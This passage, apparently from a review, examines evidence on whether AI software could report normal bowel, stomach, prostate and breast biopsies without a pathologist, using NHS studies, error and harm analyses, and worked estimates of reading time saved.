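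The studies so far used archived slides, but laboratory staff at Musgrove Park Hospital in Taunton connected their own program to the systems they used every day. *Artificial intelligence-based triage of large bowel biopsies can improve workflow* (Mayall, Goodhead and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program scored biopsies waiting in a backlog. Odd-numbered cases went through the program and even-numbered ones followed the usual route. The hospital spent £14,800 on the project, excluding staff salaries.

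The program classified each tile, discarded any classification with a probability below 75%, and labelled the whole case with the most serious classification that remained. A single tile that looked like cancer was enough to put the case at the front of the queue. This avoids the averaging problem that led CAIMAN to miss a cancer, but it causes more false alarms.

The AI group had 115 cases, of which 69 showed a polyp, cancer or inflammation. The program recognised 66 of the 69 (95.65%) as abnormal, including 40 of the 41 cancers and polyps with precancerous change. Pathologists reported the urgent cases sooner, but they still read every case, so their total workload did not fall.

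The program made some of its errors because it examined the slides at low magnification. It missed a small area of inflammation in a gland and a tiny granuloma, both of which are hard to see at that scale. Mayall and colleagues point out that human pathologists often miss such things too. The program also had no label for lymphoma or for amyloid, an abnormal protein deposit, so it could not have identified either. Mayall and colleagues concluded that AI was still some way from making diagnoses without human supervision, partly because it is difficult to train it on the many conditions that are individually rare.

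The same laboratory later tried triage on biopsies from the duodenum, the first part of the small bowel. These are attractive for AI-only reporting because so many are normal. *Duodenal Biopsy Audit* found that 73.8% of 6,245 duodenal biopsies at one large centre were normal, at least 8.8% fell within the spectrum of coeliac disease, and only 0.64% showed cancer or certain other serious growths. The audit was partly intended to find words on request forms that indicate a case should not go to AI.

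Mayall, Mayall and Bodger (2026) put 329 duodenal cases (533 slides) through the AI route and 313 cases (517 slides) through the usual one. When the program labelled tissue as normal, it was right 95.7% of the time (its negative predictive value, or NPV), so about one in 23 of these labels was wrong. For comparison, if about 74% of duodenal biopsies are normal, labelling every one of them normal would give an NPV of about 74%.

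The program correctly labelled 99.6% of the normal tissue, so its settings strongly favoured calling biopsies normal. If the share of normal biopsies was similar to that in the audit, an NPV of 95.7% implies that it also labelled about one in eight abnormal biopsies as normal. It recognised 86.7% of coeliac disease. Pathologists read every case, so these errors affected only the order in which cases were read. With AI-only reports, some patients with coeliac disease would have been told that their biopsy was normal and might have kept eating gluten.

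The program's sensitivity for adenocarcinoma was 50%, which is hard to interpret without the number of cancers. Duodenal cancer is rare, so the program could have missed just one of two cases. It might also have called a missed cancer an adenoma, in which case the biopsy would still have gone to a pathologist. The result gives no assurance that the program handles cancer safely, but it is not good evidence that half of cancers would be reported as normal.

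Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026) carried out a larger evaluation on stomach biopsies across three Welsh health boards, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*. They ran a commercial program, Ibex Gastric, on 848 consecutive cases after pathologists had reported them. They set the thresholds on 150 other cases and did not change them afterwards. Six of the 13 authors work for the manufacturer.

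The program flagged all 40 malignancies, which here include high-grade dysplasia, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 91%. It also flagged all 12 cases of low-grade dysplasia or adenoma and 93 of 98 cases of intestinal metaplasia, in which bowel-like tissue replaces part of the stomach lining and raises the risk of cancer. Of the roughly 660 cases that produced no alert, three had a condition the evaluation was looking for, so the NPV was about 99.5%.

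This figure is much better than the duodenal one, but it covers a limited list of conditions. The program highlighted gastritis and *Helicobacter pylori* infection in some cases, but the evaluation did not measure how reliably it found them. A case without an alert could therefore still show an infection that needs antibiotics. The results support research into AI-only reports that rule out cancer and its precursors in the stomach, but not into reports that call the biopsy normal.

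The Welsh evaluation also provides a rare comparison between the program's misses and those of pathologists. Pathologists had originally missed one of the 40 malignancies, which was reported as a benign ulcer, and seven of the 98 cases of intestinal metaplasia. The program did at least as well, missing none of the malignancies and five of the metaplasia cases. However, the reviewers knew both results and re-examined only the cases where they disagreed, so the figures would not include a cancer that both missed.

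In one unusual case, the program gave no lymphoma alert for a recurrent, slow-growing stomach lymphoma, but it scored the same area as highly suspicious for carcinoma. The label was wrong, but the case would still have reached a pathologist. AI-only reporting needs software that flags rare or unfamiliar diseases even when it misidentifies them, though a single case cannot show how often this would happen.

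### An example with 10,000 biopsies

To see what the large bowel results would mean in practice, suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 biopsies, of which 35% are normal, close to the average in the COBIx protocol. Suppose also that the software has a sensitivity of 99% and clears 55% of normal biopsies, as IGUANA did on average outside Coventry.

The software misses 1% of the 6,500 abnormal biopsies (65) and clears 55% of the 3,500 normal ones (1,925). It therefore issues 1,990 reports alone, of which 1,925 are correct, giving an NPV of 96.7%. About one AI-only report in 31 would be wrong, even though the software detects 99% of abnormal biopsies.

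The result changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Normal biopsies | Sensitivity | Normal biopsies cleared | AI-only reports | Wrong reports | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 99% | 55% | 1,990 | 65 | 96.7% |
| 27%, as in Glasgow | 99% | 55% | 1,558 | 73 | 95.3% |
| 50.7%, as in Oxford | 99% | 55% | 2,838 | 49 | 98.3% |
| 35% | 99% | 26%, as with CAIMAN in East Suffolk and North Essex | 975 | 65 | 93.3% |
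| 35% | 97% | 75%, IGUANA's average outside Coventry | 2,820 | 195 | 93.1% |

In the last row, the laboratory accepts a slightly lower sensitivity and issues about 40% more AI-only reports, but three times as many are wrong. In the fourth row, the software misses no more disease than in the first, but a larger share of its reports are wrong because it clears fewer normal biopsies.

These figures depend on the original diagnoses being correct. If most of the 65 turned out to be normal on a second look, as most of CAIMAN's 22 did, the NPV would be above 99%. But a second look would probably also find disease in some of the biopsies that both the software and the pathologist had called normal, so the NPV might not rise that far.

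### What the 65 errors would do to patients

The number of wrong reports is a poor measure of the harm they would do. A missed cancer could be fatal, whereas a missed patch of mild inflammation might make no difference to treatment. Developers generally train neural networks as if all errors were equally bad, and sensitivity and NPV also count them equally. Evans and Snead (2024), in *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology*, propose that researchers also record what each missed disease was, how badly the patient would have been affected, and whether the error would have delayed diagnosis or treatment.

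They point out that researchers already study pathologists' errors this way. A review of 116 studies by the College of American Pathologists found that a second pathologist disagreed with the original report in a median of 18.3% of cases, with major disagreements in a median of 5.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 65 errors, because they cover many kinds of tissue and all kinds of disagreement, and the studies used 81 different definitions of a major disagreement. But they show that zero errors would not be a fair standard for AI-only reporting.

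Evans and colleagues later applied this approach to IGUANA. It had missed 10.4% of the abnormal Coventry slides (220 slides from 164 cases), so its threshold was much less cautious than the one in the example. Surgeons and pathologists checked the patients' records and judged what would have happened if each error had gone into a report. They used the Royal College of Pathologists' five-level scale, which runs from no impact on care to major harm, such as death or the loss of an organ.

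A full assessment was possible for 129 cases, in which the program had analysed every large bowel biopsy taken at the colonoscopy. In 114 of them (88.4%), the errors would have done no harm. Ten patients would have suffered minimal harm, three minor, one moderate and one major. Of these 15 harmful cases, five involved microscopic colitis, six involved other inflammation, and one involved a signet ring adenocarcinoma, a cancer whose cells fill with mucus and do not form the usual glands.

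If the 65 errors had the same mix and each affected a different patient, about 57 patients would suffer no harm, about seven minimal or minor harm, and about one moderate or major harm. This estimate is rough because only one of the 129 cases involved major harm, so the true rate of major harm could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 4%, or nearly three of the 65 patients. A more cautious threshold would also change the mix, because it would probably catch many of the errors near the borderline but might still miss an unusual cancer that the program did not recognise at all.

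Most patients were not harmed, mainly because of other parts of their care. In 40 instances, other biopsies from the same patient showed the disease. In 39, the missed abnormality was a low-risk polyp that the endoscopist had already removed and needed no further action. Ten patients were already receiving the right treatment. When Evans and colleagues assumed that each missed slide was the only one the patient had, the share of errors causing some harm rose from 11.6% of cases to 57.1% of slides. At that rate, the 65 errors would harm about 37 patients instead of about eight, although most of the harm would still be minimal.

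Evans and colleagues consider the second calculation inflated. It is inflated for patients with several biopsies, but it is a reasonable guide for patients with only one, and a laboratory would need to know how many of its AI-only reports went to such patients. Several of the researchers have ties to Histofy, and the pathologists knew the original diagnosis when they reviewed each slide. An independent team might disagree that some of the errors were harmless. Still, the study offers much better evidence about safety than the error count alone, and it suggests that microscopic colitis and unusual cancers deserve more attention than small polyps.

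### From slides to patients

The example assumes one slide per patient, but most patients have several, and the Coventry set averaged about 2.4. Having more than one slide per patient changes both the errors and the number of reports the software could issue.

IGUANA missed 4.4% of all the Coventry slides, and 7.9% of patients had at least one missed slide, but many of these patients had other slides that showed the disease. If errors were independent, software with a 1% chance of missing each abnormal slide would miss all three slides from a patient one time in a million. The real chance is higher, because a disease that is hard to recognise on one slide is often hard to recognise on the others. IGUANA missed 46% of collagenous colitis slides, so even if its errors were independent, it would miss all three slides in about 10% of patients with three.

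The software is also less likely to clear a normal patient who has several slides. If it clears 55% of normal slides and a patient has three, it would clear all three only 17% of the time if its decisions were independent. The real figure would probably be between 17% and 55%, because some patients' tissue is easier to classify than others'. A laboratory that let the software report only when it cleared every slide in a case could therefore issue AI-only reports for far fewer than 55% of normal patients.

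Published results for IGUANA and CAIMAN do not show how large these two effects would be. In Coventry, the program had not analysed all the biopsies from some patients, so Evans and colleagues could fully assess only 129 cases. Future studies need to include every slide from each patient and report how often the software would have cleared the whole case and how often it would have been wrong.

### The COBIx validation study

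The validation study of COBIx could fill much of this gap. COBIx's developers want it to report normal large bowel biopsies on its own. The study's sponsor, University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire NHS Trust, planned to include about 33,000 slides from ten NHS sites in England and Scotland. The study has about five times as many patients as the Coventry set, and they come from hospitals with different equipment, staining and mixes of disease.

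About 9,000 of the cases come from archives and 1,000 are new. The sites take cases in sequence, except for rare diseases, which they seek out. The researchers can use the new cases to measure how long pathologists spend on normal biopsies. For each specimen, the researchers compare COBIx's answer with a study pathologist's diagnosis, and a consensus review settles any disagreement. According to the University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire NHS Trust protocol, the researchers may use up to 100 cases from each site to refine the program before the main test.

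The design has some of the same limits as the earlier studies. The consensus review covers only disagreements, so it will not find disease that both COBIx and the study pathologist miss. Adding cases of rare diseases also makes these diseases more common in the study than in ordinary practice. The researchers will need to correct for this when they estimate the NPV, or report the ordinary cases separately. Because pathologists report all the biopsies as usual, the study cannot show whether clinicians would notice and question a wrong AI-only result.

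The trust planned to publish results by the end of September 2025, but the registry still listed none in June 2026. Until they appear, the best estimates for AI-only reporting of large bowel biopsies come from IGUANA and CAIMAN, which researchers tested mainly on slides from a single hospital.

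## Evidence from prostate and breast biopsies

Most of the bowel studies used archived slides, but for prostate biopsies there is also Articulate Pro, a study of software in everyday use. Pathologists reported 1,049 of its 1,613 cases with AI assistance. They signed every report, but Browning and colleagues also published the software's own results, so it is possible to work out how often an AI-only report would have been wrong. An earlier NICE review of the same software, Paige Prostate, summarised five studies, which were mainly retrospective and did not include any from the UK.

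### Articulate Pro

The hospitals were in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. Browning and colleagues anonymise them as A, B and C, in random order. The study began in June 2022 and lasted about two years. Paige, the manufacturer, helped design the study and write the paper but did not analyse the data.

Paige Prostate labels each slide as suspicious for cancer or not, and marks the most suspicious spot. The hospitals introduced it in four phases. In phase 1, pathologists reported 564 cases without AI. In phase 2, they piloted the second read on 59 cases, 11 of them from hospital C. Phase 3 was the full second-read study, with 386 cases at hospitals A and B. In phase 4, all three hospitals used a concurrent read for 604 cases.

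The second read changed 21 reports, but 19 of the changes concerned the grade of a cancer that the pathologist had already found, so they have little bearing on benign biopsies. The other two changed a benign diagnosis, one to ASAP and the other to a tiny low-grade cancer. In the cancer case, the pathologist had already seen the suspicious spot, thought it was probably benign, and was considering immunohistochemistry, but expected the software to flag it. The software did, and after extra staining the final diagnosis was cancer. Because the pathologist may have acted differently knowing that an AI result was coming, Browning and colleagues think it too simple to say that the AI caught a cancer the pathologist missed.

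To measure the effect on workflow, they compared phase 4 with phase 1:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hours from receipt to report, without AI | 163 | 134 | 303 |
| Average hours with concurrent AI | 131 | 140 | 274 |
| Adjusted change in hours (95% confidence interval) | −30 (−41 to −20) | +6 (−8 to +21) | −29 (−61 to +3) |
| Cases with immunohistochemistry, without AI | 39% | 26% | 40% |
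| Cases with immunohistochemistry, with concurrent AI | 24% | 14% | 21% |

Only Hospital A had a statistically significant reduction in turnaround time. It handled the most study cases and had fully connected the software to its laboratory computer system. Hospital B has a second pathologist report every case and times its reports for the meeting at which doctors discuss treatment, so faster reading would not necessarily produce faster reports. Hospital C's reduction was almost as large as A's but came from fewer cases. Turnaround time covers a case's whole passage through the laboratory, most of which is waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long pathologists spent reading.

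The fall in immunohistochemistry was significant at all three hospitals, even after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses. The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and at hospital C only two of the four pathologists in phase 4 had taken part in phase 1. Still, a similar fall at three hospitals is unlikely to be due to chance. Pathologists usually order these stains because they are unsure, and the software probably made them more confident. Ordering fewer stains saves money if that confidence is justified, but it also removes tests that could have shown an AI-negative result to be wrong.

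Eight of the 11 study pathologists answered a survey at the end, separate from the one for patients and other clinicians. All eight felt confident using the software and would use it if it were available, seven of them for every case. They ranked it as most useful for supporting a benign diagnosis when it had flagged nothing. All eight agreed that, in most cases, a biopsy with no flags would prove on review to be benign or show PIN at most, and that the software did not generally miss suspicious areas. Six thought it could save reporting time. Only one expected it to reduce immunohistochemistry, although requests had fallen by more than a third at every hospital. This suggests that pathologists are not always aware of how AI changes their behaviour.

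These specialists had an interest in AI and were rating a tool whose output they could overrule. In the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), lead author Clare Verrill likewise described AI "working alongside expert histopathologists".

### The 174 AI-negative cases

In phases 3 and 4, the software flagged no slide at all in 174 of 990 cases. These are the cases that it could have reported alone, and the final diagnoses show how many of those reports would have been wrong:

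| Phase and hospital | AI-negative cases | Benign or PIN | ASAP | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second read, A | 30 | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| Second read, B | 24 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Concurrent read, A | 62 | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| Concurrent read, B | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Concurrent read, C | 30 | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 174 | 157 | 15 | 2 |

If ASAP counts as abnormal, 17 of the 174 reports would have been wrong, for an NPV of 90.2%. If only cancer counts, two would have been wrong, for an NPV of 98.9%. The software looks clearly unfit to report alone by the first definition and fairly close to fit by the second, and the definitions differ only in how they classify the 15 patients with ASAP.

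ASAP is disputed because it describes the pathologist's uncertainty more than a particular disease. The suspicious glands may be the edge of a tumour that the needle grazed, or harmless glands that resemble cancer, such as partly shrunken ones. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* (Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the International Society of Urological Pathology discourages the term. Some of the 15 errors might not count as errors if other pathologists read the slides.

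But it would be wrong to ignore all the ASAP cases, because men with ASAP are more likely to have cancer at their next biopsy, and a man who received an AI-only benign report would lose the closer monitoring. The software flagged only about 40 of the roughly 55 ASAP cases in these two phases, compared with 742 of the 744 cancers. Browning and colleagues explain that Paige's developers did not train the program to recognise ASAP as a separate category. A laboratory that wanted AI-only reports would have to decide beforehand whether missing ASAP was acceptable, and tell urologists what it had decided.

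The NPV of 90.2% also reflects how common cancer was at these hospitals, where about 81% of the 990 cases were cancer or ASAP. If the software had the same error rates in a clinic where half the cases were abnormal, its NPV would be about 97.5%.

Both figures warrant caution. With two cancers in 174 cases, the true share could plausibly be as high as 4%. Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. For phase 3 at hospital B, Browning and colleagues use 110 abnormal cases to calculate sensitivity but 107 to calculate the share missed, and the diagnoses they list add up to 110. They also give the number of benign cases in phase 4 at hospital A as both 66 and 67. These discrepancies are small, but they could matter because the numbers of errors are also small.

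A more serious limit is that the pathologists who made the final diagnoses had access to the AI output. In phase 3 this seems to have made little difference to the AI-negative cases. The pathologists had already committed to a diagnosis, and none of the 21 changes was from cancer or ASAP to benign. In phase 4 they could look at the output first. The share of AI-negative cases with a diagnosis of cancer or ASAP was 20% in phase 3 (11 of 54) and 5% in phase 4 (6 of 120), although the software was the same. Chance may explain some of the difference, and pathologists may have looked unusually carefully in phase 3, but some may also have relied on a negative output to call a doubtful case benign in phase 4. If so, phase 3 deserves more weight, even though it had fewer AI-negative cases.

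Browning and colleagues point out the contrast between the low NPV and the pathologists' high opinion of a negative result. The two are compatible because the pathologists agreed only that unflagged biopsies were benign in most cases, which is true at an NPV of 90%. A negative output that is right nine times in ten is useful to a pathologist who will examine the slide anyway, but much less useful as a final report.

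### Cancers that prostate software has missed

Earlier studies of Paige Prostate describe the missed cancers in more detail. Perincheri, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection*, tested an arrangement almost identical to AI-only reporting of benign biopsies, in which pathologists would read only the cores that the software flagged as suspicious or as unlike its training images. Of 1,876 cores from 118 patients at Yale, pathologists would have had to read only 589 (31%), but the software would have cleared 14 cores with cancer and six with atypical glands.

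Nine of the 14 cancers were on faulty scans, mostly out of focus, that the software did not recognise as faulty. At least two patients with cancer would have received a benign diagnosis because of these scans. Perincheri and colleagues excluded all the faulty scans from their headline NPV of 99.2%. That is reasonable for judging how well the software recognises cancer, but a patient with an AI-only report would also be exposed to scanning errors. A laboratory could prevent many of these errors with a stricter focus check. Perincheri and colleagues also scanned only one of the three stained levels from each core, and six more cancers were visible only on the unscanned levels.

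The other five cancers were on good scans:

- Two were foamy gland cancers, whose pale, bubbly cells can look deceptively harmless.
- One had changed in appearance after hormone treatment.
- One was a 0.5 mm focus growing around a nerve.
- One was a 1 mm focus that was easier to see on deeper sections.

Both specialists who reviewed the images without knowing the diagnosis also missed two of the five. In four of the patients, the software had flagged cancer in other cores. In the fifth, it had flagged a core with atypical glands, so a pathologist would still have seen part of the case.

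da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, found two more misses among 379 AI-negative samples from Brazil. One was a cancer that looked like atrophy, the harmless shrinkage of glands that is common in older men. The other had spread just outside the prostate and around a nerve. The software flagged another sample from each patient, so it missed none of the 50 patients with cancer. Paige employees were among the authors of both papers.

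Later work suggests that the errors are more varied than these variants, so sending biopsies from patients with a history of hormone treatment to a pathologist and retraining the software on foamy gland cancer may not prevent most of them. The Yale team had already found another foamy gland cancer that the software flagged correctly. *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection*, which tested a different program, found no obvious similarity in the appearance of the missed tumours, although poor cutting, poor staining or damaged tissue contributed to some of the misses. None of the misses changed the result for a whole case. *Generalizability of a biopsy-trained artificial intelligence algorithm to TURP and HoLEP specimens*, by another team, reports that the software missed only two cancers, both small and low-grade, in tissue removed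 to relieve enlarged prostates.

Blilie and colleagues tested their program on harder cases, using only slides for which the original pathologist had needed immunohistochemistry. The 510 slides came from laboratories in Norway, France and Switzerland, and 250 of them had cancer. At the standard threshold of 50% probability, the program missed 22 of the 250. Pathologists who reviewed the 22 decided that 18 showed at most minimal low-grade cancer, and that many of those 18 would not justify a firm cancer diagnosis even after staining. One of the 22 was probably ductal adenocarcinoma, a rare type that the program was not specifically trained to find.

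The remaining three were aggressive cancers on slides with crushed and folded tissue, and the reviewers thought a pathologist would be very unlikely to miss them. This is the most worrying kind of error for AI-only reporting, because comparing overall miss rates would hide it. A program could miss fewer cancers than pathologists do and still occasionally clear one that any pathologist would have noticed.

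When Blilie and colleagues lowered the threshold to 1%, the program detected all 250 cancers, including these three, and still cleared 185 of the 260 benign slides. This is encouraging, given how difficult the slides were. However, they tried a range of thresholds on the same slides. The share of benign slides cleared also varied, from 52% in the Swiss laboratory to 81% in the Norwegian one. They concluded that the program should support pathologists rather than work alone.

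Other recent results are similarly good but leave the same doubt about rare errors. In *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026), two versions of a program found every cancer among 462 archived cores from Helsingborg in Sweden. Among 355 from Kristianstad, one version found 99% of cancers and the other found 100%. The confidence interval for Helsingborg, 100% to 100%, cannot be right for future patients, because a sample of that size cannot rule out an occasional miss.

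*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025), which covers the deployment of Paige Prostate for Articulate Pro, rated the probability of a missed cancer as low but its severity as significant. It listed five main safeguards against such misses, including the pathologist's training, the pathologist's final decision and the option of immunohistochemistry. AI-only reporting would remove these three for an AI-negative case, leaving the testing of the software and a link that keeps each result with the right patient.

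### How often pathologists miss prostate cancer

It is hard to know how often pathologists miss cancer, because hardly anyone re-examines biopsies reported as benign. Da Silva and colleagues cite a false-negative rate of 1% to 4% for prostate needle biopsies. Individual studies give different figures, partly because they count different things.

Re-examining the earlier biopsies of men later found to have cancer is the most direct check for missed cancers. *Histopathologic Review of Previously Negative Prostatic Core Needle Biopsies* describes 87 such men, whose cancer was found between 2001 and 2006. In two of them (2.3%), the pathologist had overlooked cancer in the earlier biopsy. Both were among the 43 men whose earlier biopsy was originally reported as showing no malignancy, so the rate in that group was nearly 5%. The missed cancers were microscopic and low-grade. The study has no data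 on men who never had another biopsy.

*Diagnostic significance of reassessment of prostate biopsy specimens by experienced urological pathologists* gives a higher figure. Specialists found a missed cancer lesion in 79 of 1,325 cases referred from other hospitals (6%). But the lesions averaged 0.71 mm, and finding them changed the patient's highest cancer grade in one case. In most of these patients, the original pathologist had evidently already diagnosed cancer elsewhere in the biopsy.

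Pathologists do worse in some experiments. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which 18 pathologists read 610 biopsies. Their sensitivity was 88.7% without AI and 96.6% with it. Pathologists in such experiments often lack the extra stains and second opinions they would use in practice, so their routine sensitivity is probably higher than 88.7%.

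In the Brazilian study, the local pathologist and two others all missed cancer in four of the 50 patients who had it, though they had diagnosed ASAP in one of the four. The software flagged all four. The cancers were small and low-grade, but without it three of the men would have received a benign report. Da Silva and colleagues also stained 113 randomly chosen slides on which the software and the pathologists agreed, a check that most studies omit, and found no errors.

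Articulate Pro allows a comparison of pathologists and software on the same patients. In phase 3, before seeing the AI output, the pathologists called 67 cases benign, of which one turned out to be cancer and one ASAP. The software called 54 cases benign, of which two were cancer and nine were ASAP. The comparison is biased towards the pathologists, because they made the final diagnosis and the study had no independent panel to find cancers that both had missed. They were also specialists, whereas most British prostate biopsies go to non-specialists. Even so, the results do not support the idea that this software was already safer than the people it would replace, since the two look similar for definite cancer and the software did much worse for ASAP.

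### Ibex Galen Breast in the NHS

The figures for breast biopsies are more impressive, but much less detail is available. DEBORAH is an NHS evaluation of Galen Breast, a program made by Ibex. The Health Research Authority's *Deployment of an AI solution for supporting breast cancer diagnosis* lists Ibex as the sponsor and the study's aims as measuring turnaround time, pathologists' reading time and accuracy. Five centres took part from July 2024. Bailey (2026), a pathologist at one of them, North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust, describes the experience there and gives some early results.

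For three months, the software provided a second read. For the next nine, it read the slides first and ordered extra stains according to a fixed scheme, and the pathologist then examined everything together. Over the whole trial it reviewed 9,143 biopsies, 1,429 of them at Bailey's trust. These are the reported results:

| Finding | Sensitivity | Specificity | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant rather than benign | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
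| Invasive cancer | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) | 96.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The lower sensitivity for ductal carcinoma in situ does not necessarily contradict the 100% in the first row, since the software may have labelled the missed cases as invasive cancer, and so still as malignant.

Bailey gives no case counts for these percentages, and it is not clear whether they cover all 9,143 biopsies or only the 1,429 from his trust. Sensitivity, specificity and the share of AI-positive results that were correct (99.4%) together imply that about 40% of the biopsies were malignant. If the percentages cover only the 1,429 biopsies, the AI missed none of roughly 570 cancers, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 99.4%. If they cover all 9,143, it missed none of over 3,600, which would be much stronger evidence of high sensitivity.

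The reference standard has the same weakness as in Articulate Pro, because the pathologist saw the AI result before signing the report. When the two disagreed, one or more local pathologists arbitrated, then an outside specialist if they could not agree. Bailey says very few cases needed this. Nobody appears to have checked the benign results on which the pathologist and the software agreed. There is also no separate result for atypical changes on the border between benign and malignant, the group in which the prostate software made most of its errors.

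The trust used 79% less immunostaining on benign biopsies and saved about £12,000 overall. Its turnaround time stayed at six days while the workload rose by 16%. Bailey, once a vocal opponent of digital pathology, is enthusiastic about the software. He considers most of the technology "nowhere near ready" to work autonomously, but expects that to change soon. The full results, including patients' views, are still unpublished.

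### BRAVE and frozen sections

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, directly tested how many negative breast cases a program could remove from pathologists' workload. Their program, BRAVE, is a foundation model adapted to breast tissue with 57,271 slide images. They set its thresholds using older cases, then applied them unchanged to new cases at three centres. This is a fairer test than choosing a threshold to fit the slides under study, which the developers of IGUANA and CAIMAN did for bowel biopsies.

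BRAVE cleared 70.1% of negative frozen sections with a negative predictive value of 97.3%, so about one cleared case in 37 was malignant. Laboratory staff prepare frozen sections during an operation, while the surgeon waits for the result to decide what to do next, so speed matters more than for an ordinary biopsy. Freezing and cutting the tissue quickly can distort it. Pathologists normally examine the removed tissue again after the operation, so they could still find a cancer that the software had missed, although the patient might then need more surgery.

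Biopsies taken before surgery are closer to the proposed use of AI-only reports, and the results for them were worse. BRAVE cleared 76.9% of the negative biopsies with an NPV of 95.3%. About one in 21 of the women cleared would therefore have had a cancer that nobody in the laboratory had looked for, so it is hard to agree with Xu and colleagues that this is safe exclusion.

In the earlier tests on archived biopsies from the developers' own centres, BRAVE had an AUC of 1.000, meaning that some threshold would have caught every cancer with no false alarms. On new patients, with the threshold fixed in advance, it missed cancers. The 100% reported for Galen Breast comes from different software in routine NHS use and may well hold up, but BRAVE's results are a good reason to wait for the case counts.

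## How much pathologist time would be freed

Jia and colleagues report that large bowel biopsies make up about 10% of the tissue samples sent to laboratories, and that 30% to 40% of these biopsies are normal. A pathologist reads each normal one only to confirm that there is nothing to treat, while other patients wait to hear whether they have cancer. If software reported some of the normal biopsies, those other patients could get their results sooner, and so could the patients whose normal biopsies no longer had to wait for a pathologist. Jia and colleagues add that using AI only as support can increase the workload, because the pathologist has to check the software as well as the slide.

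Even a small saving could matter to an overloaded laboratory. If a laboratory has time to read only 95% of the biopsies it receives, its backlog grows every week. Reducing its reading by 9% would let it start catching up.

### Estimates that count slides

Early estimates of the saving were much larger than 9%. In 2021, da Silva and colleagues estimated how much time Paige Prostate could save on their Brazilian biopsies. Their two pathologists took a median of 2 minutes 2 seconds per slide image, including the report. At that speed, reading all 579 samples would take 19.6 hours, and reading only the 200 that the software flagged would take 6.8 hours.

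The resulting saving of 65.5% is the share of samples that the software called benign, because the calculation allows as much time for a benign sample as for a cancer. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledged that they may have overestimated the saving, but mainly because they left out the time for scanning and processing. Jia and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own proposal. The cases that software would report alone are probably the ones clinicians already deal with fastest, so it is misleading to present a fall in cases as an equal fall in workload.

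The estimate also counts samples rather than patients, and a patient usually has several. The software classified every sample as benign in 39 of the 100 patients. If a laboratory wanted a pathologist to read all of a patient's samples whenever the software flagged one, pathologists could skip the samples of 39% of patients, instead of 65% of all samples. In Articulate Pro, where most men had cancer, only 174 of 990 cases (18%) were AI-negative.

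*Paradigm shifts in prostate biopsy strategies in the era of precision medicine*, a 2026 review, mentions modelling studies in which AI would spare pathologists from reviewing up to 80% of biopsy cores, but notes that such figures come mostly from retrospective or hypothetical analyses.

### Measured reading times

Eloy, Marques and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies*, reported reading times for benign and malignant slides separately. Four pathologists in Porto read 105 prostate slides without AI, timed from opening the slide to entering the result in a spreadsheet. The median was 100.5 seconds for a benign slide and 253.5 seconds for one with cancer. Cancer slides took about 2.5 times as long, as expected, since a cancer needs a grade and several measurements. However, the original pathologist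 had ordered immunohistochemistry for every slide, so the benign ones were unusually difficult. A typical benign slide is probably quicker to read.

Based on these times, a benign prostate biopsy case with nine slides, the average in Articulate Pro, would take about 15 minutes to read. A case with cancer would take about 25 minutes, assuming four of the nine slides contained cancer. Clearing 18% of cases would then save roughly 11% of reading time.

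Negative slides can take the longest to read. In *A New Artificial Intelligence-Based Method for Identifying Mycobacterium Tuberculosis in Ziehl–Neelsen Stain* (2022), eight pathologists searched tissue for tuberculosis bacteria, and all of them took longest on slides where they found none. They could presumably stop once they found the bacteria, but had to search the whole slide to rule them out. Bowel biopsies are probably more like prostate biopsies, because a pathologist who finds disease also has to work out its type and severity. Separate times for normal and abnormal bowel biopsies do not seem to be available yet, but the COBIx validation study may provide them.

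### Reading time for 10,000 biopsies

The laboratory in the earlier example received 10,000 large bowel biopsies, of which 3,500 were normal. The software reported 1,990 biopsies without a pathologist, and 65 of those reports were wrong. Suppose a pathologist takes 2 minutes to read a normal biopsy and 6 minutes to read an abnormal one. These times are assumptions, but their ratio is close to the one Eloy and colleagues measured.

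Without the software, pathologists spend 7,000 minutes reading the normal biopsies and 39,000 reading the 6,500 abnormal ones, a total of 46,000 minutes (767 hours). The software's 1,925 correct reports save 3,850 minutes. The 65 abnormal biopsies that it misses would have taken another 390 minutes. The laboratory saves 4,240 minutes (71 hours), or 9.2% of its reading time, even though pathologists read 19.9% fewer biopsies.

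Looking at each of the 1,990 biopsies for half a minute would take a pathologist 995 minutes. The laboratory would still save 3,245 minutes, about three quarters of the original saving. A look this short might not catch many of the 65 errors, but it would take up fairly little of the time saved.

The results depend on the assumed times:

| Minutes per normal biopsy | Minutes per abnormal biopsy | Total hours without AI | Hours saved | Share of time saved | Share saved with a half-minute look |
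|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 333 | 66 | 19.9% | 14.9% |
| 1.7 | 4.2 (the prostate times from Porto) | 555 | 58 | 10.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 767 | 71 | 9.2% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 6 | 708 | 39 | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 450 | 131 | 29.0% | 25.3% |

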